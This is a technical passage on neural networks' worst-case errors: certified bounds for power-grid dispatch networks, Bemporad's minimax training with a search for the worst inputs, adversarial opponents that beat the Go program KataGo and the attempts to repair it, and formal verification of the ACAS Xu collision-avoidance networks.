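Exact verification becomes slow as grids and neural networks grow. *Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow* (2024) describes mixed-integer programming as scaling poorly to large power systems and complex networks, and proposes a faster algorithm. Tekeler (2026), in *Quantifying the Worst-Case Projection Error in DC-OPF Proxy Neural Networks*, calculated the largest correction a network's dispatch could need to satisfy every limit. The solver found the exact answer for grids with 3 and 14 buses, but with 37 buses the gap between its upper and lower bounds was still 55% at best.

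To reduce the worst case, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis's 2021 paper added penalties to the training loss for breaking plant limits or the conditions for an optimal dispatch. On the 118-bus grid, the best version reduced the worst violation of a plant limit from 572 to 177 MW but raised the mean error from 0.68% to 1.01%. In 2022 they found that penalising the average violation barely helped on larger grids, lowering the worst case for the 118-bus grid only from 2,374 to 2,334 MW.

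In the same paper, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis then used the exact worst case in training. In each round, they solved the mixed-integer program, kept the on and off states from the solution, and adjusted the weights to reduce the violation. For DC networks, this cut the worst case by 24% to 79% with almost no change in mean error. In one test with the full alternating-current equations, on the 39-bus grid, it eliminated plant violations. Training took one to two hours instead of three to five minutes, although the networks had only 45 ReLUs.

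A faster but inexact method, bound propagation, encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and carries these bounds through the network, layer by layer, until the output lies between two linear functions of the input. A linear function is easy to maximize over a box, because the maximum occurs where each input with a positive coefficient is at its upper limit and each input with a negative coefficient is at its lower limit. CROWN is a family of programs that use this method.

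In the example with two loads, x + y lies between −2 and 2, so max(0, x + y) is at most (x + y)/2 + 1. Since max(0, x) is at least zero, the output is at most (x + y)/2 + 1, which cannot exceed 2. This bound is correct but twice the true maximum. The α-CROWN version adjusts the slopes of the lines. Replacing zero with x/2, which is also never above max(0, x), changes the limit to y/2 + 1 and lowers the bound to 1.5. The β-CROWN version splits the domain according to whether a ReLU is on or off. Splitting at x = 0 reduces the bound to 1.33, and splitting again at x + y = 0 gives the true maximum, 1. With enough splits, the method becomes as thorough as the mixed-integer program but can also become as slow.

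*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) uses the basic version of CROWN in training. The CROWN bound depends on the network's weights through simple formulas, so a gradient method can reduce it directly. The paper adds a penalty equal to the average certified violation over all the plants, lines or buses concerned. It uses the full alternating-current equations and grids with 57 to 793 buses.

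Giraud and colleagues trained two types of network. Power networks predict the plant settings, and a conventional program then calculates the currents and voltages in the rest of the grid. CROWN cannot analyze that program, so it can certify only the plant settings. Voltage networks predict the voltage at every bus. Formulas give all the other quantities from these voltages, so CROWN can check every limit. After training, they used the slower versions of CROWN to search for the smallest upper bound on violations they could prove, with a time limit of 100 or 300 seconds.

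The table shows how far the voltage networks violate plants' active-power limits. One unit is 100 MW, the usual convention for these test grids. The sampled maximum comes from 5,000 test cases.

| Buses | Sampled maximum without penalty | Certified bound without penalty | Sampled maximum with penalty | Certified bound with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.10 | 68.89 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 118 | 1.21 | 70.98 | 1.48 | 2.32 |
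| 300 | 3.80 | 171.85 | 3.70 | 17.20 |
| 793 | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |

The penalty reduced the certified bound by a factor of 10 to 820, but this does not prove that the true worst case fell. The bound of 3,820 units is 29 times the total load of the 793-bus grid, and Giraud and colleagues attribute such figures mainly to loose enclosures and the time limit. On the 118-bus grid, the true worst case lies between 1.21 and 70.98 units without the penalty and between 1.48 and 2.32 with it. These ranges overlap, as they do for the other three grids, so the penalised network could be slightly worse. But its worst case is known much more precisely, and its bound of 2.32 units, unlike 70.98, is low enough to be usable by an operator who must plan for the worst.

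The bound on line overloads also fell, to zero on the 57-bus grid and by a factor of at least 7 on the other grids. The certified plant violations fell by 44% to 89%.

The effect on average accuracy varied. Power networks kept the same cost accuracy on all four grids. Voltage networks' cost accuracy stayed at 97.2% on the 57-bus grid, fell from 99.9% to 98.8% on the 118-bus grid and from 97.8% to 95.8% on the 300-bus grid, and rose from 97.4% to 98.8% on the 793-bus grid. But on the 793-bus grid, the average share of each bus's active load that the predicted voltages accounted for fell from 89.5% to 84.9%. Training the voltage network for that grid took 28 hours instead of 20.

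Giraud and colleagues also broke down the certified violations of the penalised 118-bus voltage network by plant. More than 70% of the plant limits had violations below 0.5% of the plant's capacity, but one generator had a violation of 10.8%. They explain that the penalty averages the worst cases of all the plants instead of targeting the largest, so one plant with a large violation has little effect on it.

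Trimming the load ranges brought nearly all the power networks' certified violations close to zero. For the voltage networks, large certified violations remained even on very small domains. Giraud and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear formulas that convert voltages into power, which keep the enclosures loose. The voltage results therefore do not show whether those networks' true errors are concentrated at the boundary.

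### Loads that never occur together

The worst corner may be unrealistic. One town's load may be at 60% there while its neighbour's is at 100%, although weather and working hours tend to move both together. Venzke and colleagues did not estimate how likely their worst loads were, so the 998 MW might come from a combination of loads that will never occur.

Independent random loads are also unrealistic in a way that favours the network. If 99 loads of equal size vary independently between 60% and 100%, nearly all of 100,000 samples have a total load between 75% and 85% of the maximum. Operators expect cold evenings when every load approaches 100%, but these are at a corner of the domain that such samples would almost never include.

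*Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) verifies networks on a domain in which all loads rise or fall by a common percentage, and each can deviate from it by at most another 5 percentage points. A final step in each network makes the dispatch match total demand and keeps every plant within its limits. The dispatch can still overload lines, which adds a large penalty to its cost. The worst-case error is the largest extra cost, in dollars, compared with the optimal dispatch.

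| Common swing in load | 57 buses | 118 buses | 300 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 141 | 6,217 | 546,038 |
| Up to 1% | 142 | 7,918 | 564,263 |
| Up to 5% | 179 | 14,330 | 651,164 |
| Up to 10% | 432 | 68,556 | between 651,164 and 3.8 million |
| Up to 20% | 3,837 | 69,109 | between 651,164 and 9.3 million |

The solver did not finish within six hours for the last two entries in the 300-bus column. The worst case for those two entries must be at least as large as for a 5% swing, because their wider domains contain the 5% domain.

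These results answer part of the objection. On the 300-bus grid, large errors do not require loads at opposite extremes. Even with no common swing, when every load is within 5% of its reference value, the worst extra cost is 84% of its value with a 5% swing. On the two smaller grids, the worst case grows 27-fold and 11-fold as the common swing increases to 20%, but a common swing is the most realistic kind of change in demand.

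The objection still partly holds, because the individual deviations of up to 5 points can combine in the most harmful pattern, and Chen and colleagues did not calculate how likely that pattern is. They also tested different networks from those of Venzke and colleagues, so their results do not show how much of the 998 MW would remain on a more realistic domain. An operator could calculate this by adding limits on the total load or on the difference in load between neighbouring towns, since the method of Venzke and colleagues works on any domain defined by linear inequalities.

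A faster search does not reliably replace the exact calculation. Chen and colleagues also looked for bad loads by following the gradient of the extra cost from many starting points. On the 300-bus grid with a swing of 1%, this search took 7 seconds to find an extra cost of $562,348, almost equal to the exact worst case, which took 166 seconds to calculate. On the 118-bus grid with a swing of 20%, it found only $6,049, less than a tenth of the exact worst case. On a 1,354-bus grid with the same swing, the largest extra cost that any method found was $578,732, while the best upper bound was $236 million.

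### Checking each dispatch before using it

Some engineers doubt that a network's worst case should decide whether it is used. In *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025) accept that networks whose extra costs average below 1% can exceed 100% in the worst case. But they argue that screening networks by verification takes a lot of computation and leads to "overly pessimistic conclusions", because in practice only a small fraction of cases go badly. They propose checking each answer as the network produces it.

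The check relies on linear-programming duality. Every linear program that minimises a cost has a dual, a second linear program whose feasible solutions all give lower bounds on that cost. Klamkin and colleagues train one network to propose a dispatch and another to propose a solution of the dual, with final steps that make both solutions feasible. The optimal cost then lies between the value of the dual solution and the cost of the dispatch. The difference between these two values is a certified bound on the extra cost of the dispatch for that particular set of loads, and computing it does not require the optimal dispatch. If the bound is within the user's chosen tolerance, the system accepts the dispatch. Otherwise it sends the problem to a conventional solver.

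Klamkin and colleagues ran 240,000 cases on a grid with 9,241 buses. With a tolerance of 1%, the program combining the networks with the solver was up to 925 times as fast as the solver alone, which means it rarely needed the solver. By construction, the combined program's extra cost is at most 1% for every set of loads, however badly the networks perform. The worst-case error of the whole program therefore matters more to the operator than that of the networks alone.

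This solution requires a quick way to bound the error of a single answer, which exists for linear programs but not for most other problems. It also guarantees the cost but not the speed, because the 925-fold gain applies only to loads like those in the test. If the networks did poorly on an unusual day's loads, the program would send most cases to the solver, and an operator who had counted on faster answers would have to wait for the solver.

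## Training on the worst inputs found: a pendulum model and a Go program

A developer who cannot easily check each answer has to reduce the model's own worst-case error. One approach is to search for inputs where the model does badly, add them to the training data, and train again. This worked well for small models of a pendulum and a controller. Retraining KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, largely stopped the attacks its developers already knew about, but newly trained opponents still beat it in many games.

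### A smooth substitute for the largest error

Bemporad's method applies when the developer can calculate the reference function at any input, for example by solving a differential equation, and wants a small neural network to replace that calculation. The natural training loss, the largest error over the N training points, is not smooth, which disrupts fast training methods that estimate its curvature. Bemporad therefore minimises a smooth substitute,

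(1/γ) log Σ (e^(γeₖ) + e^(−γeₖ)),

where eₖ is the signed error at training point k and γ is a positive number chosen by the developer. The exponentials make the largest errors dominate the sum, whichever sign they have. The result is never below the largest error and never exceeds it by more than log(2N)/γ, so it approaches the true maximum as γ grows.

With γ = 10, Bemporad's default, and errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the formula gives 0.507. The largest error accounts for 94% of the loss's total sensitivity to the three errors, compared with 62.5% in least squares. If all three errors are ten times smaller, its share falls to 63%, and the smoothed loss behaves almost like least squares, because the formula is roughly a constant plus γ/2 times the mean squared error when γ times each error is well below 1. A developer who wants to keep reducing the maximum must therefore raise γ as the errors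 shrink.

### Searching, adding and refitting

Training on a fixed set of points controls the error only at those points, so Bemporad adds a search:

1. Choose some starting points, at random or on a grid, and calculate the correct output at each.
2. Fit the network by minimising the smoothed loss.
3. Search the whole input domain for the input with the largest error.
4. Stop if that error is below the target or the planned number of rounds is over. Otherwise, add the input and its correct output to the training set and return to step 2.

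This is close to Remez's exchange algorithm, except that Bemporad's loop never drops an old point. More importantly, each of Remez's refits is exact and gives a lower bound on the minimax error, whereas network training can end in a poor local optimum and gives no such bound. If the worst-case error is still too large after 50 rounds, the developer cannot tell whether the network is too small or badly fitted. The largest error can also rise from one round to the next, so Bemporad keeps the network from the best round. An optional small penalty on the mean squared error discourages the network from fitting the added points at the expense of the rest.

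### A bump, a pendulum and a controller

Bemporad's example with two inputs is a narrow bump of height 1 in the middle of a unit square,

e^(−30[(x₁ − 0.5)² + (x₂ − 0.5)²]).

It is above half its height on only 7% of the square. The network had two layers, of ten and five units, and the loop added 50 points to an initial 100. The run took 114 seconds, 106 for training and 8 for searching. Minimising the worst-case error did not minimise the mean squared error, the same trade-off as in fitting a straight line to eˣ.

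The pendulum has friction and a spring that stiffens as it turns. A model has to predict the pendulum's angle and angular velocity 0.1 seconds later from their current values and the torque applied by a motor. The domain covers angles from −π to π radians and, in either direction, velocities up to 5 radians per second and torques up to 2 newton-metres. For each of the two predictions, Bemporad fitted a network of ten ReLUs plus a linear function of the torque, starting with 100 points and adding 50. Each run took about two and a half to three minutes. The largest errors found were 0.081 radians (4.6 degrees) for the angle and 2.64 radians per second for the velocity, which Bemporad gives as relative errors of 2.8% and 5.7%.

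The second percentage understates the velocity model's error for slow motion. It implies a reference velocity of about 46 radians per second, but no starting velocity in the domain exceeds 5, and an error of 2.64 is more than half of that. The high velocities come from the spring, which accelerates the pendulum by about 3,200 radians per second squared at an angle of π. Within a single time step, the pendulum can therefore leave the domain for which the error was measured. If an engineer fed each prediction back into the model to look further ahead, the limit of 2.64 would soon no longer apply.

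The third example is a controller that chooses each command by solving an optimisation problem about the system's future behaviour. A network that imitates it has four inputs: the target, the previous command, and two numbers describing the system's state. Bemporad trained the same kind of network with and without the search.

| Training method | Training points | Root-mean-square error | Largest error found | Time |
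|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, random points | 100,000 | 0.025 | 0.399 | 70 s |
| Smoothed maximum, random points | 100,000 | 0.023 | 0.398 | 79 s |
| Smoothed maximum with search | 2,000 | 0.017 | 0.065 | 2,233 s |

The controller may change its command by at most 0.5 per step, so an error of 0.4 is 80% of the largest permitted change. With the search, the error falls to 13% of that change. The three networks differ far less in average error than in largest error, and an engineer who checked only the averages would not have noticed the problem with the first two.

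The search can require far more exact solutions than the 2,000 used as training points. Each round may compare the network with the exact controller at up to 2,000 inputs before adding one of them to the training set, so 1,000 rounds can require two million exact solutions. These took only 281 seconds because this controller is fast to compute. The same search would be impractical with a reference simulation that takes an hour per run.

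Without the search, the smoothed loss made almost no difference, perhaps because a few large errors barely changed it. If γ was 10 and the program did not rescale the errors, each of the 100,000 points added at least 2 to the sum inside the logarithm, or at least 200,000 in total, while a point with an error of 0.4 added only about 55. For the errors that remained after the search, which were 0.065 or less, the smoothed loss weights points almost as least squares does. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the training set, half of which consisted of inputs that had once been the worst. Weighted least squares works in a similar way when it gives extra weight to the ends of an interval. Bemporad did not test the search with an ordinary least-squares loss, which would have separated the two effects.

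### What 2,000 evaluations guarantee

Bemporad describes the largest error found as a guaranteed bound, provided the search finds the true maximum. The search uses the DIRECT algorithm, which divides the domain into boxes and evaluates the error at their centres. It then subdivides the boxes that look most likely to contain a larger error, judging by their size and the error at their centre. If it runs for long enough, it evaluates points as close as desired to every input in the domain.

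Bemporad's proof uses this property. If K is a Lipschitz constant for the error, then for any tolerance δ, DIRECT evaluates a point within δ/K of the worst input after some finite number of steps. The error at that point is at most δ below the true maximum. The proof does not give the number of steps needed, and in the experiments each search stops after at most 2,000 evaluations.

The bump's steepest slope is about 4.7. If the network is no steeper, K is at most 9.4. With 2,000 evaluations on an evenly spaced grid, no input is more than 0.016 from the nearest point, so the true maximum could exceed the largest error found by up to 0.15. Reducing this uncertainty to 0.001 would take about 44 million evaluations, or roughly an hour at the speed of Bemporad's searches. A developer could do this once, after training. With four inputs on a unit cube and the same slope, reaching 0.001 would take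 about 8 × 10¹⁵ evaluations.

The errors of 0.081, 2.64 and 0.065 are therefore the largest among the points sampled by a well-directed search, not certified bounds. They may well be close to the true maxima, since DIRECT concentrates on promising regions and these networks are small. Bemporad acknowledges that global searches become much harder as the number of inputs grows, which may limit the method to small problems.

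A missed maximum matters most when the model has to separate safe inputs from unsafe ones. In another example, Bemporad approximates a set of permitted points in the plane by a simpler set that must lie entirely inside it. After training, Bemporad runs a global search for the forbidden point that the model accepts by the widest margin, then tightens the acceptance threshold by that margin. The margin was 0.078 for a polygon and 0.036 for a neural network. If the search misses a forbidden point with a wider margin, the tightened test still accepts that point.

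### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The Go program KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself. Before each move, it can explore possible continuations, and the number of positions it visits measures how much it searches. With a few thousand visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

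For a game-playing program, the input domain is all the ways an opponent might play, and the worst case is the best result any opponent could achieve. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody can calculate this result. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, searched for it by training opponents against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponents could query the copy's network on any position but had no access to its weights. The win rate of the best opponent found is a lower bound on the worst case, like any sampled maximum.

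Wang and colleagues' first opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to end the game too early. The opponent took 20 GPU-days to train (a GPU-day is one day of work by one graphics processor), 0.13% of what KataGo's own training used. They then added a rule that stopped KataGo from ending games early, and the opponent lost all 1,000 of its games. But when they repeated the training against the repaired program, they found a different and more serious weakness. The new opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, and then captures it.

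This opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The opponent generally plays so badly that human amateurs beat it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. Its confidence therefore could not be used to check individual answers in the way that is possible for power dispatch.

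A Go expert among the researchers learned the strategy from game records and then, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games on a public server. Players had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. In ordinary games, KataGo had faced people and programs that were trying to play well, and they seldom produce the positions that expose it.

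A similar gap appears in a digital card game. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026), agents that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 percentage points against an opponent trained to beat them. Each result comes from one training run, so a repeat could give a different gap.

### How the repaired versions did

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against a version using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained that opponent further against the repaired program, and its win rate rose to 47% at 4,096 visits.

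In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In the first, they retrained KataGo against the latest opponent and then trained the opponent against the new KataGo, for nine rounds in all. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table gives the win rates of opponents trained against each version. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of the work.

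| Version of KataGo | Win rate with less search | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 97.3% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023, practice on attack positions | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023, more such practice | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024, more such practice | not given | 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 81% at 512 | 42% at 65,536 |
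| Transformer network | not given | 78% at 65,536 |

The repairs helped somewhat. The undefended program lost 82% of games even when it searched with a million visits, while the first four repaired versions lost between 17.5% and 56% with far less search. But a reliably defended program would lose almost none of these games, because the opponents are weaker than human amateurs at ordinary Go.

The differences between repaired versions are harder to interpret, because each win rate depends on how well the attack was trained. The May 2024 version had trained on positions from the attack that won 27% of games against its predecessor, but a newer attack beat it in 56% of games. The 27% figure may be lower because the earlier attack was weaker.

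In the nine-round experiment, the programs from rounds five, six and eight seemed unusually hard to beat, but the opponent from the last round beat all nine programs. Tseng and colleagues concluded that those three programs were probably no more robust than the final one and that the opponents trained against them had got stuck. A developer who stopped after round five would have thought the program was fixed, when the search for its weaknesses had failed.

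In each round of retraining, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the opponent it was training on, and it could still beat earlier ones. But all the opponents used variants of the ring attack, which differed in features such as the ring's size and position or the stones inside it. Human players find these variants about equally easy to counter, but KataGo had to learn them one by one, and what it learned from one did not reliably carry over to the next.

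Tseng and colleagues then tested the final program against a new opponent, trained outside the loop and without access to the intermediate programs. This opponent used less than 5% of the final program's training computation. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, again by capturing a ring, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The opponent from the last round of the loop, which used 26% of the final program's training computation, won 42% at 65,536 visits. The repair would have seemed to work if the new opponent's games at 4,096 visits had been the only test.

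Defending KataGo against the ring attack also did not protect it from other attacks. Another opponent won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits by repeatedly getting it to give away two stones for no benefit. This attack took 6% as much computation as training KataGo and worked less well when KataGo searched more.

### Newer programs and human players

KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a rule for judging whether stones are safe that works locally but fails for large groups. The project page for *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* similarly lists ring-shaped groups among the patterns that the architecture of AlphaZero, whose training method KataGo follows, cannot handle effectively. It proposes mixing convolutional and transformer layers. But Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer with no convolutional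 layers, and it still lost 78% of its games. They suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore these positions. Their transformer was smaller and weaker than KataGo's main networks, and they do not rule out that a much deeper one would avoid the problem.

In mid-2026, KataGo's developers released their own transformer networks. The analysis service AI Sensei reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that its analysis is significantly stronger, with fewer misread fights, but this concerns ordinary play. There appears to be no published test of these networks against newly trained opponents.

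Ordinary matches do not fill this gap. In July 2026, the top-ranked professional Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo by two games to one (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). He received a two-stone handicap in each game. He also had extra time, because humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms (Go Magic, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, 2026).

A month later, Ke Jie, the winner of eight major titles, said in a livestream that the strongest programs could still be beaten by deliberately chaotic play, even with a nine-stone handicap in the program's favour. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), which reported the remarks, gives no win rates or program versions, so they are weak evidence about the 2026 networks, though they are consistent with the earlier experiments.

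### Why the loop worked better for the small models

Go has a far larger domain than Bemporad's examples above, which have at most four inputs. In those examples, both the network and the reference function change gradually, so correcting the network at one input usually helps at nearby inputs. In Go, adding a single stone can change whether a whole group lives or dies. Two positions that look almost the same may need opposite judgements, so a limit on slope guarantees little about untested positions.

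The search also takes much less computation for small models. For the controller, Bemporad's program spent about 0.3 seconds looking for each new worst input, and searching took 13% of the total time. In the nine-round Go experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as retraining the program, so Tseng and colleagues could train only a few attacks, most of which turned out to be variants of one another. Neither search was exact, but a developer with a two-input model can run a finer search and bound what it missed. No comparable method bounds the win rate of Go opponents that nobody has trained. The certified bounds that engineers have used to train power-grid networks apply when each numerical input lies within a set range, and they don't cover everything an opponent might do in a game.

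Two newer experiments fall between these cases. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026), one learned program steers the turbines of a wind farm while another falsifies their sensor readings. Training the two against each other in repeated rounds gave a controller that produced 8% more power than the baseline in its worst case. The other controllers' worst cases were losses of 32% and 39%. These figures cover only the attackers and five wind conditions tested, so a new attacker might do more damage.

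*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes eight rounds of attack and repair on the control programs of a simulated car and a humanoid robot. New attacks defeated earlier repairs, later repairs recovered some of the losses, and some failures persisted. Midway through, the attacks began to target the new defence itself. Each machine had only one run, so it is hard to say how typical this pattern is.

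More rounds might still make KataGo reliable. Wang and colleagues found that attackers needed more computation for each point of win rate against the repaired program than against the original, and they think that much more training of this kind could make attacks require too much computation to find. Tseng and colleagues propose developing ways to generate varied attacks with less computation, since defending against any fixed attack takes little. They also suggest training against many different opponents, or updating the program while an attacker is still learning to exploit it.

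A perfect Go player would presumably beat any existing program, so the worst case over all possible opponents is not a useful target. Tseng and colleagues instead asked whether KataGo makes losing mistakes that a human would avoid, how much computation it takes to train an opponent that beats it, and whether more search during play removes the weakness. A developer can answer the second question with the opponent's win rate and the computation used to train it. For example, one opponent won 81% of its games against KataGo at 512 visits and was trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train KataGo. This result shows only that an attack is possible with that much computation, and a better training method might need less.

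## An aircraft collision-avoidance network: when the largest error is not the danger

KataGo's users want to avoid losing games, so an opponent's win rate measures the harm directly. For most learned models, testers instead measure the difference from a reference function, and a large difference may do no harm. In ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, a neural network can get a score badly wrong and still give the right advice, while a much smaller error can turn the aircraft the wrong way.

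### A score table and 45 networks

ACAS Xu gives the drone one of five advisories every second. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is necessary, and the other four call for a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second) to the left or right. The choice depends on seven quantities: the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

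The reference function is a table that holds a score for each advisory at each of 120 million combinations of the seven quantities. The score balances the risk of collision against the disruption of unnecessary alerts, and the system issues the advisory with the highest score. The table takes up more than 2 GB, but older certified aircraft computers need it to be below about 120 MB. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a neural network that reproduces the table in 2.4 MB.

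On average, the network's scores were close to the table's. Its root-mean-square error was 0.92, while the table's scores have a standard deviation of about 18. Its advisory differed from the table's in 2.02% of the states, or about 2.4 million. But the network took 50 times as long to run as the table, so Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small ones, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Each has five inputs, five outputs and about 300 ReLUs. Julian and colleagues report the average errors above only for the single large network. For the small ones, they report the results of simulated encounters.

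### Large errors, small errors and near ties

Suppose there are only two advisories, left and right, and consider two invented encounters.

| Encounter | Advisory | Table's score | Network's score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder ahead and to the left | Left | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| | Right | 80 | 75 | 5 |
| Intruder almost head-on | Left | 50.0 | 50.2 | 0.2 |
| | Right | 50.1 | 50.0 | 0.1 |

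In the first encounter, the network has a score error of 30 but still advises a right turn, as the table does. In the second, no score error exceeds 0.2, but the network advises a left turn where the table advises a right. A search for the largest score error would return the first encounter and miss the second.

If each of the network's scores is within ε of the table's, the best score can fall by at most ε and every other score can rise by at most ε. The advisory can therefore change only where the table's two best scores are within 2ε of each other, and the network's advisory always has a table score within 2ε of the best. A certified bound on the score error would therefore have some value.

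However, each score in the table assumes that the later advisories will be good. In the head-on encounter, either turn avoids the intruder if the drone keeps turning the same way. If small errors make the network alternate between left and right every second, the turns cancel out and the drone flies almost straight at the intruder. The real table discourages such reversals because its scores also depend on the previous advisory.

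When Julian and colleagues trained a network to minimise the mean squared error, its scores were accurate, but it preserved only 72–74% of the table's turn advisories. The two best scores are often almost equal, so small errors can change which one ranks first. They then increased the penalty for underestimating the best advisory's score or overestimating any other. Errors in the opposite directions, which leave the advisory unchanged, kept the ordinary penalty. The new network preserved 90–94% of the turn advisories.

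A small worst-case score error was also impossible for this table. If the system is already advising a turn, and flying straight would bring the two aircraft within 4,000 feet of each other, the table subtracts a penalty from the score for clear of conflict. Far from the intruder, this penalty makes the score drop abruptly from about 0 to −15 or less. A network's output is continuous, so its worst-case error near such a jump is at least 7.5, however large the network is.

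Julian and colleagues found large errors around this jump. They removed the penalty from the training data and instead used a formula to subtract it from the network's output. In simulations, the rate of near mid-air collisions fell from 1.85 to 1.56 per 10,000 encounters. Large score errors can therefore be harmful, but the change also improved the fit elsewhere, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from removing the largest errors.

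Even errors that leave the advisory unchanged can matter if another part of the system uses the scores. After a strong turn, ACAS Xu lowers the scores for weak turns and "clear of conflict" to avoid ending the alert too early. The new training penalty had widened the gap between the best advisory's score and the others, so this adjustment changed the networks' advisories less often than it changed the table's. Julian and colleagues retrained the networks to match the adjusted advisories, and the collision rate fell to 1.45 per 10,000.

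### Ten properties and a counterexample

Checking the advisories directly avoids having to decide which score errors matter. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) lists ten properties that the 45 networks should have. Each property specifies a region of inputs and a condition the output must meet throughout that region. The times below are totals for the runs that finished.

| | Situation | Required output | Networks | Result | Hours |
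|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder | Clear of conflict scores better than a set threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, unsettled for 4 | 110 |
| 2 | Same as 1 | Clear of conflict is not the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Not clear of conflict | 42 | Proved | 7.8 |
| 4 | Slower intruder straight ahead, flying the same way | Not clear of conflict | 42 | Proved | 3.5 |
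| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder at least 12,000 feet away and not ahead | Clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | Unsettled | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, after weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Refuted | 11 |
| 9 | Intruder near, after weak right | Strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 |
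| 10 | Intruder at least 36,000 feet away | Clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

The Reluplex program looks for an input that violates the property. It writes the network as a set of linear equations, with one variable for each ReLU's input and another for its output. It adds the limits of the input region and the negation of the required condition. It then adjusts the variables with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. A ReLU's two variables may be inconsistent at first, and the program repairs such pairs one at a time. If it repairs the same pair five times, it splits the problem into one case with the ReLU on and another with it off. Any values that satisfy all the constraints, including the ReLUs, give a counterexample. If every case ends in a contradiction, the property holds.

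The mixed-integer programs used for power grids also choose between on and off for each ReLU, but Reluplex postpones these choices and avoids most of them. After it split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the limits on the variables often determined the state of all the others. Gurobi, a commercial solver for mixed-integer programs, solved only three of eight simple test problems on these networks, with a limit of four hours for each. Reluplex solved all eight, each in at most 93 seconds. However, it uses rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues do not rule out wrong answers caused by rounding.

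The counterexample to property 8 showed a real fault in the network. In this property's region, the intruder is behind the drone and to its right, flying in almost the same direction, and the two aircraft are 100 seconds from losing vertical separation. Reluplex found an input for which the network advised neither continuing the weak left turn nor clear of conflict, and its output was inconsistent with the table. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues planned to correct it by retraining the network.

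The 35 refutations of property 2, by contrast, revealed a mistake in the property rather than in the networks. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so "clear of conflict" can rank last even when the intruder is far away, and the engineers decided that this was acceptable.

A list of properties can also leave most of the domain unchecked. Property 3 applies only when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and almost exactly ahead, with both aircraft close to their top speeds. That region is about one part in 40 million of each network's input domain. Only property 7 covers the whole domain of a network, and Reluplex timed out on it.

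Verifiers are now much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the same ten properties, with the first four checked on all 45 networks, for a total of 186 cases. Three of the 13 competing programs settled every case within the limit of 116 seconds, including those Reluplex had failed to settle. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with splitting, took 0.3 to 2.5 seconds for many of the cases. Reluplex had taken an average of 2.7 hours for each proof of property 1, on older hardware.

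Three other programs lost points on these cases for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, one of them 46 times. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but if a verifier reports that none exists, they have to trust it. Ladner and colleagues hope the competition will eventually require proofs that another program can check.

### Following the aircraft through an encounter

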